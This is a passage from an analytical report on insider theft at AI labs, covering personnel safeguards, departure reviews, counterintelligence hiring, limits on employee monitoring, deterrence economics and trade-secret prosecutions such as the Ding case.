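| Canary traps | ISL4 | Give recipients slightly different false details | Honest staff may rely on the false details |
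| Two-person access | ISL4 | Stops anyone from opening the most sensitive insights alone | The second person approves out of habit |
| Mandatory leave and rotation | ISL4 | Lets a stand-in see the absent person's work | Misses a single act of copying |
| Duty to report relationships | ISL4 | Reveals conflicts of interest and possible coercion | People conceal the relationships that matter most |
| Travel approval | ISL4, with outright bans possible at ISL5 | Keeps staff away from places where recruiters operate freely | Recruiters can also approach people at home or online |

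Marking copies of a message to identify a leaker can be very simple. Elon Musk wrote in 2022 that Tesla had once caught a leaker by sending staff emails that looked identical but each had a unique pattern of one or two spaces between sentences. Ten gaps allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different patterns, enough for a company of 1,000 people. The mark disappears if the leaker retypes the message with normal spacing.

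A canary trap varies the content between copies, so the differences can survive retyping. RAND's examples include altered training recipes and parameter settings. Those are risky at a research company, where a colleague might spend a million dollars of computing power on a false setting. A false project name or meeting date would be safer.

Mandatory leave comes from banking, where US regulators recommend that staff in sensitive posts take two consecutive weeks off each year. An embezzler often has to adjust the books every day to hide missing money, and a stand-in will notice when the adjustments stop. Copying a file doesn't require daily adjustments, so at an AI lab mandatory leave is more useful for people who hold continuing power, such as an administrator who has been quietly approving improper access requests.

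Reporting duties depend on honesty, and on the company applying them to its leaders. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that by the time a security professional raises concerns, an executive may be too emotionally invested to listen. A duty to report relationships would be most valuable for executives, but somebody, probably a board member, needs the authority to enforce it against the chief executive.

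At ISL4, RAND also describes a surveillance programme that combines data on building entries, trips to high-risk places, unusual meetings and the content of messages. Leading companies have probably not fully reached that level. *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026), which relays a Financial Times report on recent security reviews, puts Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level 3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below level 3.

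### The weeks around a resignation

People who plan to leave have a new use for what they know, less to lose from a breach, and access that will soon end. The main evidence on timing comes from CERT, a security research group at Carnegie Mellon University that collects insider cases. In 2011, CERT researchers Michael Hanley and Joji Montelibano reported that more than half of the insiders who stole intellectual property took at least some of it within 30 days of leaving. If engineers stay four years on average and half of all thefts occur in the final month, that month carries as much risk as the previous 47 months combined.

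CERT's collection contains only discovered thefts. Companies check the logs of people who leave more closely, so they find more of the thefts that happen around departures. The true share of thefts that happen around departures is probably lower than in CERT's collection, but it would have to be much lower for leavers not to deserve special attention.

Other CERT research describes two kinds of thief. "Entitled independents" take work they consider theirs, usually shortly before leaving for a new job. "Ambitious leaders" want to build a business or supply another organisation, and they may recruit colleagues and plan for much longer. A review of an employee's last month would probably catch many in the first group, but it would have missed Ding's main uploads, which ended about eight months before he resigned.

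Departures also carry a risk of sabotage. In 2005, CERT and the US Secret Service published a study of 49 insiders who had sabotaged their employers' computer systems. Most had a grievance beforehand, and 59 percent were former employees or contractors when they attacked. Many could do damage only because the company had left an account open or failed to change a shared password.

RAND lists structured exits at ISL2, so even a company with modest security should have them. A sound procedure would go roughly as follows:

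1. **On the day someone gives notice,** security staff review the person's file transfers for at least the previous 30 days. Hanley and Montelibano suggested searching for emails with large attachments sent outside the company, and an AI lab should add cloud uploads and code downloads. The review has to look backwards because a careful thief copies first and resigns afterwards.
2. **During the notice period,** the company reduces access to what the person needs for the handover.
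3. **At the exit interview,** a manager names the projects that remain secret, in writing, and asks about any company material on personal devices and accounts.
4. **At the end of the last day,** or before the conversation in a dismissal, administrators close every account, cancel badges and cloud keys, change shared passwords and collect devices.
5. **For some months afterwards,** the company keeps the logs and an image of the laptop and watches for attempts to use old accounts.

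The workload is manageable, since a company of 5,000 people that loses a tenth of its staff each year would review about two leavers per working day. The review does not protect what leavers remember, and for that knowledge, how the company treats them on the way out may matter more than the paperwork. Nearly all leavers are innocent, many will stay in the same small industry, and marching them out under guard gives them a reason to share what they know.

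### Counterintelligence teams at AI companies

AI companies expanded their counterintelligence staff sharply in 2026. By mid-November, Anthropic had hired 33 people for this work that year, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, according to Ma. OpenAI had hired 22, up from nine in 2025, and Nvidia had hired 16. Most of the jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year.

Reuters compiled these figures from Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, and Fortune repeated them. Revelio does not sell security services, so it has little reason to exaggerate the threat, but its totals depend on which job titles it counts as counterintelligence. *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), from the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, gives the same numbers but uses a word that can mean recruitment as well as completed hires. Both companies were growing quickly, so the share of staff in these roles may have risen less than the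 totals did.

Job advertisements give a better idea of the work. According to 虎嗅网, OpenAI advertised in early 2024 for an insider-risk investigator with three years' experience, at $140,000 to $275,000. In 2026 it wanted a senior investigator with eight years' experience and a US security clearance, at $230,400 to $500,000 plus equity. That person would run months-long inquiries, combine logs and access records with interviews, and work with human resources, lawyers and sometimes the police. Anthropic's openings included one for an engineer to track hostile hacking groups and an internal-risk role involving sensitive interviews with staff.

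Many of the labs' security recruits come from government. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and that Anthropic had recruited from US intelligence agencies to monitor its own staff. OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Before its stock-market listing, Anthropic told investors that it had been targeted by "individuals seeking employment under false identities", and warned that states or competitors might pressure staff after they join.

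Unlike most engineers, former intelligence officers know how intelligence recruiters approach people. They are also used to workplaces where staff have accepted government vetting and investigators have legal powers that no company has. 虎嗅网 reports that security officers recommend checks on employees' social lives and finances, and even polygraphs, which federal law restricts.

Some of the most alarming claims come from people who sell protection. Christopher Falkenberg, who told Reuters that demand for experienced staff exceeds supply, runs the security firm Insite Risk Management. The chief executive of Strider, who said that big technology companies are targeted "in the same way" as countries, sells intelligence about that threat. Even the Facade paper opens with a figure from a Ponemon Institute survey sponsored by Proofpoint, which sells monitoring software. In that survey, the share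 of companies with more than about 20 insider incidents a year rose from 53 percent in 2018 to 67 percent in 2022. More than half the incidents were careless mistakes, so the survey provides little information about spies.

### Warnings to staff and warnings from staff

In October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was training employees to recognise seduction by foreign agents. The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026) and the German news item *Zeitung* (2026) both relay that report, so neither independently confirms it. According to The Korea Daily, the briefings described how Russian agents sent women with champagne to American diplomats' hotel rooms, then tried other women and men. Security rules at leading labs also included using privacy screens on public transport and wiping whiteboards so that cleaners could not read them. Company-branded clothing was another concern.

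Such training is cheap and addresses the routes that most worried RAND's experts. An engineer who knows that an approach may begin with a flattering invitation has a chance to report it early. Nobody has published evidence that the briefings change behaviour, and lurid examples could lead staff to watch for lavish approaches but still answer a friendly stranger's technical questions.

Five people told Reuters that OpenAI employees had raised security concerns with top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's release in 2022, AsiaOne reports. They said some employees concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. One source said that in August 2026 an executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on improving its security infrastructure. OpenAI said it invests heavily in security and that its recent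 actions show its security programme is working. If employees think leaders ignored their warnings for years, they have less reason to report new concerns.

### False accusations and suspicion by nationality

An unfounded inquiry can ruin a career. In 1999 the US government arrested Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos, after an investigation into whether China had obtained a warhead design. Prosecutors brought 59 charges, and he spent nine months in solitary confinement. He then pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling defence information, and the judge apologised for how the government had held him.

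Suspicion also affects people nobody has accused. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities in 2021 and 2022, near the end of a Justice Department campaign against Chinese economic espionage. About 72 percent said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. People with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer. Even so, AI labs recruit from the same population and could drive people away by treating them with suspicion, as the US government did with Qian Xuesen.

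The reaction to Abdulrahman Alfozan's arrest shows how quickly suspicion of one person can spread to a whole group. Two days after the Justice Department announced the charge against the engineer, Sexton (2026) raised the question of spying by foreign staff in general in *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?* The article's summary called Alfozan a spy, although no court had tried him. Inside a company, the same reasoning leads staff to report colleagues' accents and holidays. Managers can reduce this by telling staff to report specific conduct, such as a request for files outside someone's project, and by tracking whether foreign-born employees face more inquiries that find no wrongdoing.

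### Whether monitoring or good management lowers the risk

Monitoring can reduce theft. Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to detect theft by waiting staff, and found that losses from the thefts the software could identify fell by about 22 percent. But selling a training method is rarer and harder to recognise in records than taking cash from a till.

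Other studies suggest that monitoring has side effects. Chase Thiel and colleagues gave 200 American employees tasks on which they could cheat, and told half of them they were under electronic surveillance. That half cheated more. The researchers think this is because people who feel watched take less responsibility for their own conduct, and they found the effect was weaker among people who thought their employer treated them fairly. Daniel Ravid and colleagues combined 94 samples of monitored workers and found slightly higher stress and no improvement in performance. Workers' attitudes were better where employers explained the monitoring and kept it limited.

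The best evidence on fairness comes from a field experiment that Jerald Greenberg reported in 1990. A manufacturer cut pay by 15 percent for ten weeks at two plants. At one, the company's president explained the reasons at length and with evident regret. At the other, staff got a brief announcement. Theft rose at both plants, but considerably more at the one with the brief announcement, and it fell back when normal pay returned. There was no such rise at a third plant, which had no pay cut.

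In a small survey of organisations with insider-threat programmes, Andrew Moore and colleagues at CERT found in 2016 that those whose managers treated staff more supportively reported fewer deliberate insider incidents. The survey cannot show which caused which, since a company may become less supportive after a theft. Together, the studies make it likely that fair treatment reduces theft motivated by resentment. It would do little against someone who joined on a foreign intelligence service's instructions.

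A lab can act on both findings by telling staff what it monitors and why, limiting the closest surveillance to the few people with the most valuable access, and informing anyone it wrongly restricted that the inquiry cleared them. It should also treat pay disputes, cancelled projects and layoffs as security events.

### Legal limits on watching employees

American employers have wide freedom to monitor their own systems. Federal law generally forbids intercepting communications without consent, but a company usually gets that consent through a policy that staff accept when they join. It may also read messages stored on its own servers, but it may not use a password it finds on a work laptop to enter an employee's private email account.

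California goes further by requiring everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it, so a lab can't secretly record conversations in its own meeting rooms to look for leakers. The state constitution's right to privacy also binds private companies. In *Hernandez v. Hillsides* (2009), an employer had hidden a camera in an office to find out who was using a computer at night. The state's Supreme Court treated this as an intrusion but excused it because the employer had a serious reason and limited where and when it filmed. A duty to disclose romantic relationships would raise similar questions, and a company could defend it more easily for the 20 people who know every secret than for all 5,000 staff. California's privacy statute also entitles employees to know what personal data a large company collects about them.

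New York requires written notice of electronic monitoring. Federal labour law restricts surveillance of staff who are organising a union or discussing pay. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights held that employees keep some privacy even on a work account. It ruled for an engineer whose employer had read his messages without properly warning him how far the monitoring went.

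Using these tools to hunt for a whistleblower is especially dangerous for a company. An alert that an employee sent test results to a government address looks the same whether the employee is leaking or making a protected report, so a lawyer should see it before the employee's manager does. In 2018 British regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the writer of an anonymous letter through the bank's own security team.

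## Whether the threat of punishment deters insiders

An employer that catches a thief discourages other staff only if they expect theft to cost them more than it pays. The economist Gary Becker put this idea into a formal model in 1968. Let *G* be the thief's gain, *p* the chance that somebody catches and punishes the thief, and *S* the cost of the punishment, expressed in money. The threat deters the theft when

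*p × S > G, or S > G / p*

Suppose a competitor offers an engineer $5 million for a training method. To deter the sale when the chance of punishment is 30 percent, the penalty must seem as bad to the engineer as losing $16.7 million. If the chance is 60 percent, a penalty equivalent to losing $8.3 million is enough. In this model, doubling the chance of punishment deters as much as doubling the penalty.

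The example assumes that the thief keeps the money even after conviction, but courts can confiscate property that comes from the offence and must order restitution, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage*. If punishment always includes losing the $5 million, the thief profits only by escaping punishment, and the further penalty must exceed (1 − *p*) × *G* / *p* to deter the theft. That is $11.7 million when *p* is 30 percent and $3.3 million when it is 60 percent. But many insiders want a better job or a head start for their own company, and a court can't easily confiscate either.

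### What the calculation leaves out

Most engineers would not sell a training method even if they were certain nobody would find out. Loyalty, friendship and conscience restrain them, so a company that suffers no thefts can't conclude that the threat of punishment is working.

Ideology changes what counts as a gain. Klaus Fuchs gave away atomic secrets because he was a communist, and no prosecutor could have estimated his *G* in dollars. Under coercion, an insider also loses something by refusing. If a foreign government threatens an engineer's family, and the engineer would give $20 million to keep them safe, then stealing the method is worth $25 million in total. To deter the theft at a 30 percent chance of punishment, the penalty would have to be worse for the engineer than losing about $83 million. A company can help that engineer more by making it safe to report the threat than by increasing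 the penalty.

People also misjudge the risk. Deterrence depends on the engineer's own estimate of *p*, and an engineer who puts it at 5 percent will ignore any penalty worth less than $100 million, however good the company's monitoring is. Shamena Anwar and Thomas Loughran followed about 1,300 serious young offenders and found that they raised their estimate of the risk after an arrest and lowered it after crimes they got away with. An insider who copies a few files without consequences may likewise come to see the risk as lower.

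### Two federal offences

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes two kinds of trade-secret theft federal crimes. For both, prosecutors must prove that the information was a trade secret and that the defendant knowingly took, copied, passed on or received it without permission. Attempts and conspiracies are also crimes. Section 1831, the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* provision, covers theft for a foreign government. Bloomberg Law's *An Analysis of Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* describes section 1832 as a general trade-secrets statute that requires no evidence of foreign spying. The maximum penalties below are for one count against an individual and come from Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

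| | Economic espionage (section 1831) | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must stand to benefit | A foreign government, a body it controls, or its agent | Anyone other than the owner |
| What the defendant must have intended or known | That the offence would benefit that government, body or agent | That someone else would benefit economically and the owner would be harmed |
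| Link to trade | None needed | The secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce |
| Maximum prison term | 15 years | 10 years |
| Maximum fine | $5 million | $250,000 |

To get the longer prison term, prosecutors must prove what the thief intended for a foreign state, and when. Linwei Ding's espionage convictions failed on that point. The lawyers Adams and Brown (2026), in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, observe that even a defendant's ineptitude can undermine the proof. Ineptitude may suggest that the thief had no settled plan, including any plan to help a government.

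Prosecutors can meet the standard. The Second Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court in New York, upheld the conviction of Xiaoqing Zheng, a General Electric engineer, for conspiring to commit economic espionage. His businesses in China dealt with government bodies during the conspiracy, so prosecutors did not have to infer his earlier intentions from later events.

### Maximum terms and real sentences

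After the jury convicted Ding in January 2026, San Francisco's chief federal prosecutor, Craig Missakian, said that theft of such technology "will not go unpunished", and a Google vice president welcomed "a clear message" about serious consequences (Axios, *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China*, 2026). Ding faced up to 70 years if a judge imposed consecutive maximum sentences on his seven remaining counts, but he received a sentence of one day less than a year.

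Other sentences have varied enormously:

| Person and employer | Convicted of | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Dongfan Chung, Boeing | Six counts of economic espionage and other offences | 15 years 8 months |
| Hanjuan Jin, Motorola | Theft of trade secrets; acquitted of economic espionage | 4 years |
| Chenguang Gong, a defence research company | One count of theft, after a guilty plea | 3 years 10 months |
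| Xiaoqing Zheng, General Electric | Conspiracy to commit economic espionage | 2 years |
| Anthony Levandowski, Google | One count of theft, after a guilty plea | 18 months; pardoned before serving any |
| Linwei Ding, Google | Seven counts of theft | One day less than a year |

Chung, who passed on secrets about the Space Shuttle and a rocket, received the longest sentence in the ranking in JD Supra's *Don't Do the Crime*. Gong transferred more than 3,600 files, some about sensors that detect nuclear missile launches, according to the Justice Department. His case suggests judges treat military secrets more severely than commercial ones, though six cases are too few to establish that. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case* describes a man in Arizona who conspired to steal semiconductor designs and was sentenced only to the time he had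 already spent in custody.

*Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"*, a study in the Cardozo Law Review, found that convicted defendants with Chinese names were sentenced to 25 months on average, and those with Western names to 11 months. Nearly half of the defendants with Western names received only probation, compared with about a fifth of those with Chinese names. A typical sentence is therefore a small fraction of the maximum, and an engineer who looked up the law and expected ten years would greatly overestimate the punishment.

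One reason is that the federal sentencing guidelines, which judges must consider but need not follow, depend heavily on the victim's financial loss, and someone who copies a file leaves the original in place. Ding's lawyers argued for a guideline range of zero to six months because Google had suffered no actual loss, and asked for three months of home confinement, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). Actual loss is a poor measure of the harm from stolen AI secrets, which may come years later, through a competitor's better model or a foreign state's weapon. But a large estimated loss doesn't guarantee a long sentence. Lewis Brisbois' *Sentencing Disparities Can Lead to Increased Uncertainty for Victim Companies* cites a biotech chief executive who was sentenced to a year and a day in a case worth more than $101 million.

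### What a thief loses without a trial

An employer can dismiss a thief and cancel their unvested shares without convincing a jury. Other labs may then refuse to hire the person. For a well-paid engineer, these losses can easily be worse than a short prison term.

Suppose the engineer who was offered $5 million has $4 million of unvested shares, and would earn $700,000 a year less for ten years because no leading lab would hire a known thief. The career losses come to $11 million. Suppose also that the engineer would pay $3 million to avoid a year in prison. If the lab detects half of all thefts, reports half of those it detects, and half of the reported thefts end in prison, the expected penalty is

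*0.5 × $11 million + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × $3 million ≈ $5.9 million*

This is just above the gain, and the career losses account for nearly all of it. There are two ways to strengthen the threat:

| Change | Chance of detection | Prison term | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1 year | $5.9 million |
| A sentence ten times as long | 50% | 10 years | $9.3 million |
| Better detection | 80% | 1 year | $9.4 million |

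On these invented figures, raising detection from 50 to 80 percent deters slightly more than making the prison sentence ten times longer. Most cases drop out before anyone is sent to prison, while the employer can impose the career losses as soon as it is sure of the theft.

The balance is different for people who are leaving anyway. Someone who resigns gives up unvested shares whether or not they steal, and someone who plans to start a company in Beijing may not care about their reputation at labs in San Francisco. For them the expected penalty is little more than the $375,000 from the risk of prison, so criminal law matters most for this group, which is also the hardest for prosecutors to reach.

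Reputational damage isn't certain either. Levandowski admitted stealing a file from Google's self-driving car project before joining Uber. The judge rejected home confinement because it would encourage other brilliant engineers to steal, but President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. Levandowski kept running his own company, which makes self-driving systems for trucks.

### What criminologists have found

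Daniel Nagin, a criminologist at Carnegie Mellon University, has reviewed the research on deterrence several times, most fully in 2013. He concluded that the certainty of getting caught deters crime much more effectively than the severity of the punishment. The evidence that certainty deters comes mainly from policing. Crime falls, for example, when police concentrate patrols on the street corners where most of it happens. Nagin found little evidence that making long sentences longer deters enough people to justify the cost.

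A study of Florida offenders by David Lee and Justin McCrary gives reason to doubt that harsher sentences deter much crime. Expected sentences there rise sharply on an offender's 18th birthday, when adult courts take over. If severity mattered much, offending should also drop sharply at 18, but it barely did.

Becker's formula treats the certainty and severity of punishment as interchangeable, so it needs some adjustment to fit these results. People give less weight to events far in the future. If an offender gives each further year in prison 20 percent less weight than the year before, a ten-year term weighs only about 4.5 times as much as a one-year term. Someone who expects to escape punishment may not think about the sentence at all.

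Most of this research concerns burglary, assault and drug crime, often by young men acting on impulse. An engineer who spends months copying files has time to consider the consequences and a career to lose, so would probably respond more to both the risk of being caught and the severity of the punishment. The closest experimental evidence comes from Nagin and Greg Pogarsky, who gave students a trivia quiz with a cash bonus and a chance to cheat. Students cheated less when detection was more likely, but not when the punishment was harsher. This supports the view that the likelihood of detection also matters more than severity for educated people, although the quiz bonus was far smaller than $5 million.

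Research on white-collar crime is thinner. David Weisburd and colleagues compared convicted white-collar offenders who went to prison with similar offenders who did not, and found no significant difference in the share rearrested over about ten years. The study did not test whether imprisoning offenders deters their colleagues. A 2014 review of corporate crime by Sally Simpson and colleagues found weak effects from legal penalties alone and more promising results from combining inspections, education and sanctions.

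For ordinary employees, a lab should probably put its effort into detection before asking for longer prison sentences. It also has to make detection visible, because staff can't see an analyst reading access logs the way drivers can see a police car. Staff would learn more about the risk from a short account of a real case, without names, than from a list of maximum penalties.

There are no comparable studies of agents working for a foreign state. The state may train an agent to avoid detection, pay them for taking the risk and help them leave the country. All three weaken the threat of prison, and neither employers nor courts control them.

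### Thefts that companies do not report

Criminal punishment usually requires the victim to call the authorities. In a 2014 survey of cybercrime against American organisations, in which CERT took part, respondents said they had handled about three-quarters of insider incidents internally, with no legal action or police involvement. Common reasons were that they couldn't identify the culprit, lacked evidence or thought the damage was too small to pursue. The survey covered all kinds of electronic misconduct, so the share handled internally may be lower for thefts of valuable trade secrets.

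Federal law is meant to reduce one of the companies' fears, that a prosecution will expose their trade secrets. Under section 1835 of the U.S. Code, the judge must make whatever orders are needed to keep the information confidential, and the owner can explain under seal why it should stay secret. These measures don't protect the company's reputation. Defence contractors and universities sent the government more than 22,000 reports of suspicious contacts in its latest annual count, according to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026). Nobody publishes an equivalent figure for AI labs.

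A thief who is quietly dismissed still loses a job. But if the company agrees to say nothing, the next employer hires the person without knowing about the theft, and colleagues may believe that the thief moved on by choice. This silence spares the company embarrassment but removes most of the dismissal's deterrent effect on the rest of the industry.

### Suspects who leave the country

The United States has no extradition treaty with China or Saudi Arabia. If half of the insiders who would otherwise face punishment can reach such a country first, a 60 percent chance of punishment falls to 30 percent, and the penalty needed to deter a $5 million theft doubles from $8.3 million to $16.7 million.

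Ali Alzabarah left for Saudi Arabia the day after Twitter questioned him. Federal agents stopped Hanjuan Jin at the airport on her way to China, where she hoped to use thousands of downloaded Motorola secrets to get a job with a defence contractor, according to Quimbee's *United States v. Hanjuan Jin*. Quick cooperation between a company and the police can therefore deter insiders more than a higher maximum sentence.

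Not every foreign defendant flees. Courthouse News reported that Judge Chhabria let Ding stay free between the verdict and sentencing because the judge found no flight risk, and Ding appeared for his sentencing. Those who do flee may never again be able to visit a country that would extradite them, which matters much more to a researcher who wants an international career than to one returning home for good.

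### Federal enforcement in 2026

On 2 December 2026 The New York Times reported, citing six people, that the Trump administration had disbanded the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, according to the Indian news agency IANS. The Justice and Commerce departments had set up the strike force in February 2023 to stop hostile states from obtaining sensitive technology. According to the report, it had charged 25 criminal cases by the end of 2024, an increase of 50 percent. A White House official responded that the administration had taken "a series of enforcement, counterintelligence and policy actions" to protect American technology. As quoted, the official neither confirmed nor denied that the strike force had been disbanded.

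Steptoe's *FBI Warns of Evolving Tactics in Trade Secret Theft and Economic Espionage*, a law firm's note from earlier in 2026, treats the strike force as mature and links it to a growing number of prosecutions. The firm may have written the note before the change, or may not have known about it. The note's main example of success was the espionage verdict against Ding, which the judge later threw out.

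The strike force handled illegal exports as well as insider theft, so its closure doesn't show how many insider cases will now go unprosecuted. Local prosecutors can bring insider cases without the strike force. In May, Missakian named trade-secret theft and economic espionage among his top priorities, according to Bloomberg Law's *Silicon Valley Prosecutor Targets Foreign Corporate Spying* (2026), and his office charged Abdulrahman Alfozan in October.

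In November the Justice Department created a Super Intelligence Task Force to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI, as Dille (2026) reported in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*. The task force is also the department's main link to a similar body at the White House. Its stated purpose is to guard against misuse of advanced AI by foreign states, criminals and others, which only partly overlaps with preventing theft from AI labs. It is too new to have a record.

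Former officials think the counterintelligence effort has been too small for years. H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, told Defense One (2026) that counterintelligence "has lagged way behind" because counterterrorism drew resources away after 2001. An opinion article in The Bulwark accuses the FBI's current leaders of abandoning a strategy of blocking foreign agents before they do damage.

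None of this gives the chance that an insider who steals AI secrets will face charges, and the deterrence model depends on that chance.

### Lawful research and the China Initiative

The Justice Department's most determined recent attempt to deter technology theft was the China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022. It began with economic espionage but expanded to cases against professors who had left Chinese funding or positions off grant forms. *MIT Technology Review* had identified 77 cases by late 2021. Only about a quarter included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, and nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage.

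In one disclosure case, prosecutors accused Anming Hu, a nanotechnology professor in Tennessee, of hiding his work for a Beijing university from NASA. A judge acquitted him on every charge (LexisNexis, *Prof. Anming Hu Acquitted*, 2021), but by then he had lost his job and spent more than a year under house arrest. When the Justice Department ended the China Initiative, its national security chief, Matthew Olsen, said he had found no bias in the department's decisions, but that grouping the cases under that name had created a harmful perception of bias.

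A broader study of the Act, summarised in SCCEI's *Racial Profiling under the Economic Espionage Act*, found that defendants of Chinese heritage faced more counts on average but were more likely to be acquitted or have their cases dismissed. Those convicted tended to receive harsher sentences than defendants with Western names. More serious offences could explain some of the gap in sentences, but they wouldn't explain the higher rate of dismissals and acquittals.

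Wrongful charges weaken deterrence as well as harming innocent people. If an honest researcher faces a chance *q* of the same punishment, staying honest no longer guarantees safety, and the threat deters theft only when

*(p − q) × S > G*

With *p* at 30 percent and *q* at 5 percent, the penalty needed to offset a $5 million gain rises from $16.7 million to $20 million. An honest researcher can escape the 5 percent risk only by avoiding the work or leaving the country. Yu Xie and colleagues found in their survey that many researchers had considered leaving. Related research found that departures of Chinese-born scientists from the United States rose by about 75 percent after the initiative began, although the pandemic and better-paid posts in China probably contributed.

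The initiative's defenders could cite a real problem, since Chinese agencies were recruiting American engineers during those years. Prosecuting people for theft only when there was evidence of it, and leaving paperwork errors to universities and funding agencies, would have addressed the problem with much less harm to research.

### The employee and the state behind them

An employee who steals a secret for a foreign government may go to prison, but the government keeps whatever it received. The threat of punishment affects that government mainly by making recruits more expensive. In the earlier example, the engineer faced an expected penalty of $5.9 million. A foreign intelligence service could pay the engineer that much, a low price for a secret that would save years of research, and still stay within the $10 million that RAND assumes for an OC4 operation.

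The United States can instead punish the companies that benefit. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, in force since January 2023, requires sanctions on foreign people and companies that engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. The government first used it in February 2026, against Operation Zero, a Russian firm that sells customers, including the Russian government, secret methods of breaking into software. According to the State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026), Peter Williams, an Australian working for an American defence contractor, had stolen eight such methods.

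In October the government used the same law against Ding's company, Zhisuan, together with the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus and three of its funds. China Money Network reported in *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) that Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About… The First Use of Economic Sanctions* argues that sanctions may help where lawsuits and prosecutions fall short because the thief or the beneficiary is abroad. Sanctions should worry an investment firm that wants American partners. A broker that serves Russian agencies has less to lose, and a ban on buying shares wouldn't affect an intelligence service, since it doesn't sell any.

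Governments sometimes respond to threats aimed directly at them. In September 2015, with American sanctions reportedly in preparation, China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed with President Obama that neither country would support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The security company FireEye reported the next year that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen steeply. But the fall had begun in 2014, before the agreement, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

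Prosecutors have occasionally caught a foreign state's own intelligence officer. Xu Yanjun, who worked for China's Ministry of State Security, tried to obtain jet-engine secrets from an engineer at GE Aviation. Belgian police arrested him in 2018 after American investigators lured him there, and in 2022 an American court sentenced him to 20 years. Two years later, he went home in a prisoner exchange. His six years in custody may make other officers more careful about where they travel, but they also now know that their government may get them back.

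## How personnel measures and technical controls depend on each other

Punishment can deter an insider only if somebody can show who took the secret, which usually requires a technical record. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement requires the same kind of record. xAI could ask a court to enforce Xuechen Li's agreement because its security logs showed the alleged copying, and without them it would have had little evidence of a breach.

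A log is good evidence only if it identifies a person. If six engineers share one administrator password, the log shows which account was used but not who used it, so each of them can blame the others. Engineers can set up separate accounts, but these identify people only if staff don't share passwords.

Technical controls depend on personnel measures too. An employer's authority to keep detailed logs comes largely from the policies and agreements that staff accept when they join. A compartment restricts access in practice only if software blocks everyone who is not on its access list, but managers have to keep that list accurate. If nobody records that an engineer has changed teams, the engineer keeps the old access and the software raises no alert.

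A few technical controls can provide evidence of intent. Anthropic (2026) lists security measures it planned in October 2024, including fake model weights that alert the security team when someone accesses them. Hardly anyone has an honest reason to open a decoy, so an alert is much stronger evidence of bad intent than a record of someone opening a real file. But decoys only work on people who don't know which files are fake, which excludes the staff who plant them.

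### The people who run the controls

Somebody has to be able to change permissions, approve software and repair the logging system. Edward Snowden had worked as a system administrator, a job that typically gives one person access to many other people's files. In August 2013 Keith Alexander, the director of the National Security Agency, said the agency would cut its system administrators by about 90 percent and automate much of their work. Automation reduces the number of people a company has to trust, but the remaining administrators can do more damage. They need the closest vetting, and somebody else should hold a copy of the logs that the administrators can't alter.

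A rule that two people must approve each access to weights also depends on how carefully those people check requests. If one employee in 1,000 is willing to steal, the chance that two employees picked at random are both willing is about one in a million, but a thief can also succeed if a colleague approves the request without reading it. If colleagues do this for nine requests in ten, the rule stops only one attempt in ten. Anthropic's 2024 plans required a written justification for each request and made the access temporary, which gives the second person something to check and limits the damage if they don't check it.

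### When thieves seek out access

Companies often describe their safeguards as layers, each of which stops some of the attacks that get through the others. It is tempting to multiply the layers together. Suppose a lab has 3,000 staff, of whom 0.1 percent are willing to steal the weights and 2 percent have access to them. One attempt in ten defeats the technical controls. If each willing person with access tries once a year, the lab can expect

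*3,000 × 0.001 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.006 thefts a year*

or about one every 167 years. The lab has three willing thieves and 60 people with access, and the calculation assumes that a thief is no more likely than anyone else to be among the 60.

People willing to steal the weights are probably more likely than other employees to have access to them. They will apply for jobs that involve the weights, volunteer for the right project or befriend the person who grants access. Foreign intelligence services also focus on recruiting people who already have access. If half of the willing thieves have access, the lab can expect 3 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 thefts a year, or one about every seven years. That is 25 times the risk if thieves were no more likely than anyone else to have access, even though the number of thieves, the number of people with access and the software are the same.

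The correct formula uses conditional probabilities, in which each chance takes account of what came before:

*expected thefts = staff × P(willing) × P(access, if willing) × P(success, if willing and with access)*

The last term, the success rate, can also be higher than it looks because some people with access help run the controls. If one in five thieves with access is an administrator who succeeds in 80 percent of attempts, and the others still succeed in 10 percent, the average success rate rises to 24 percent.

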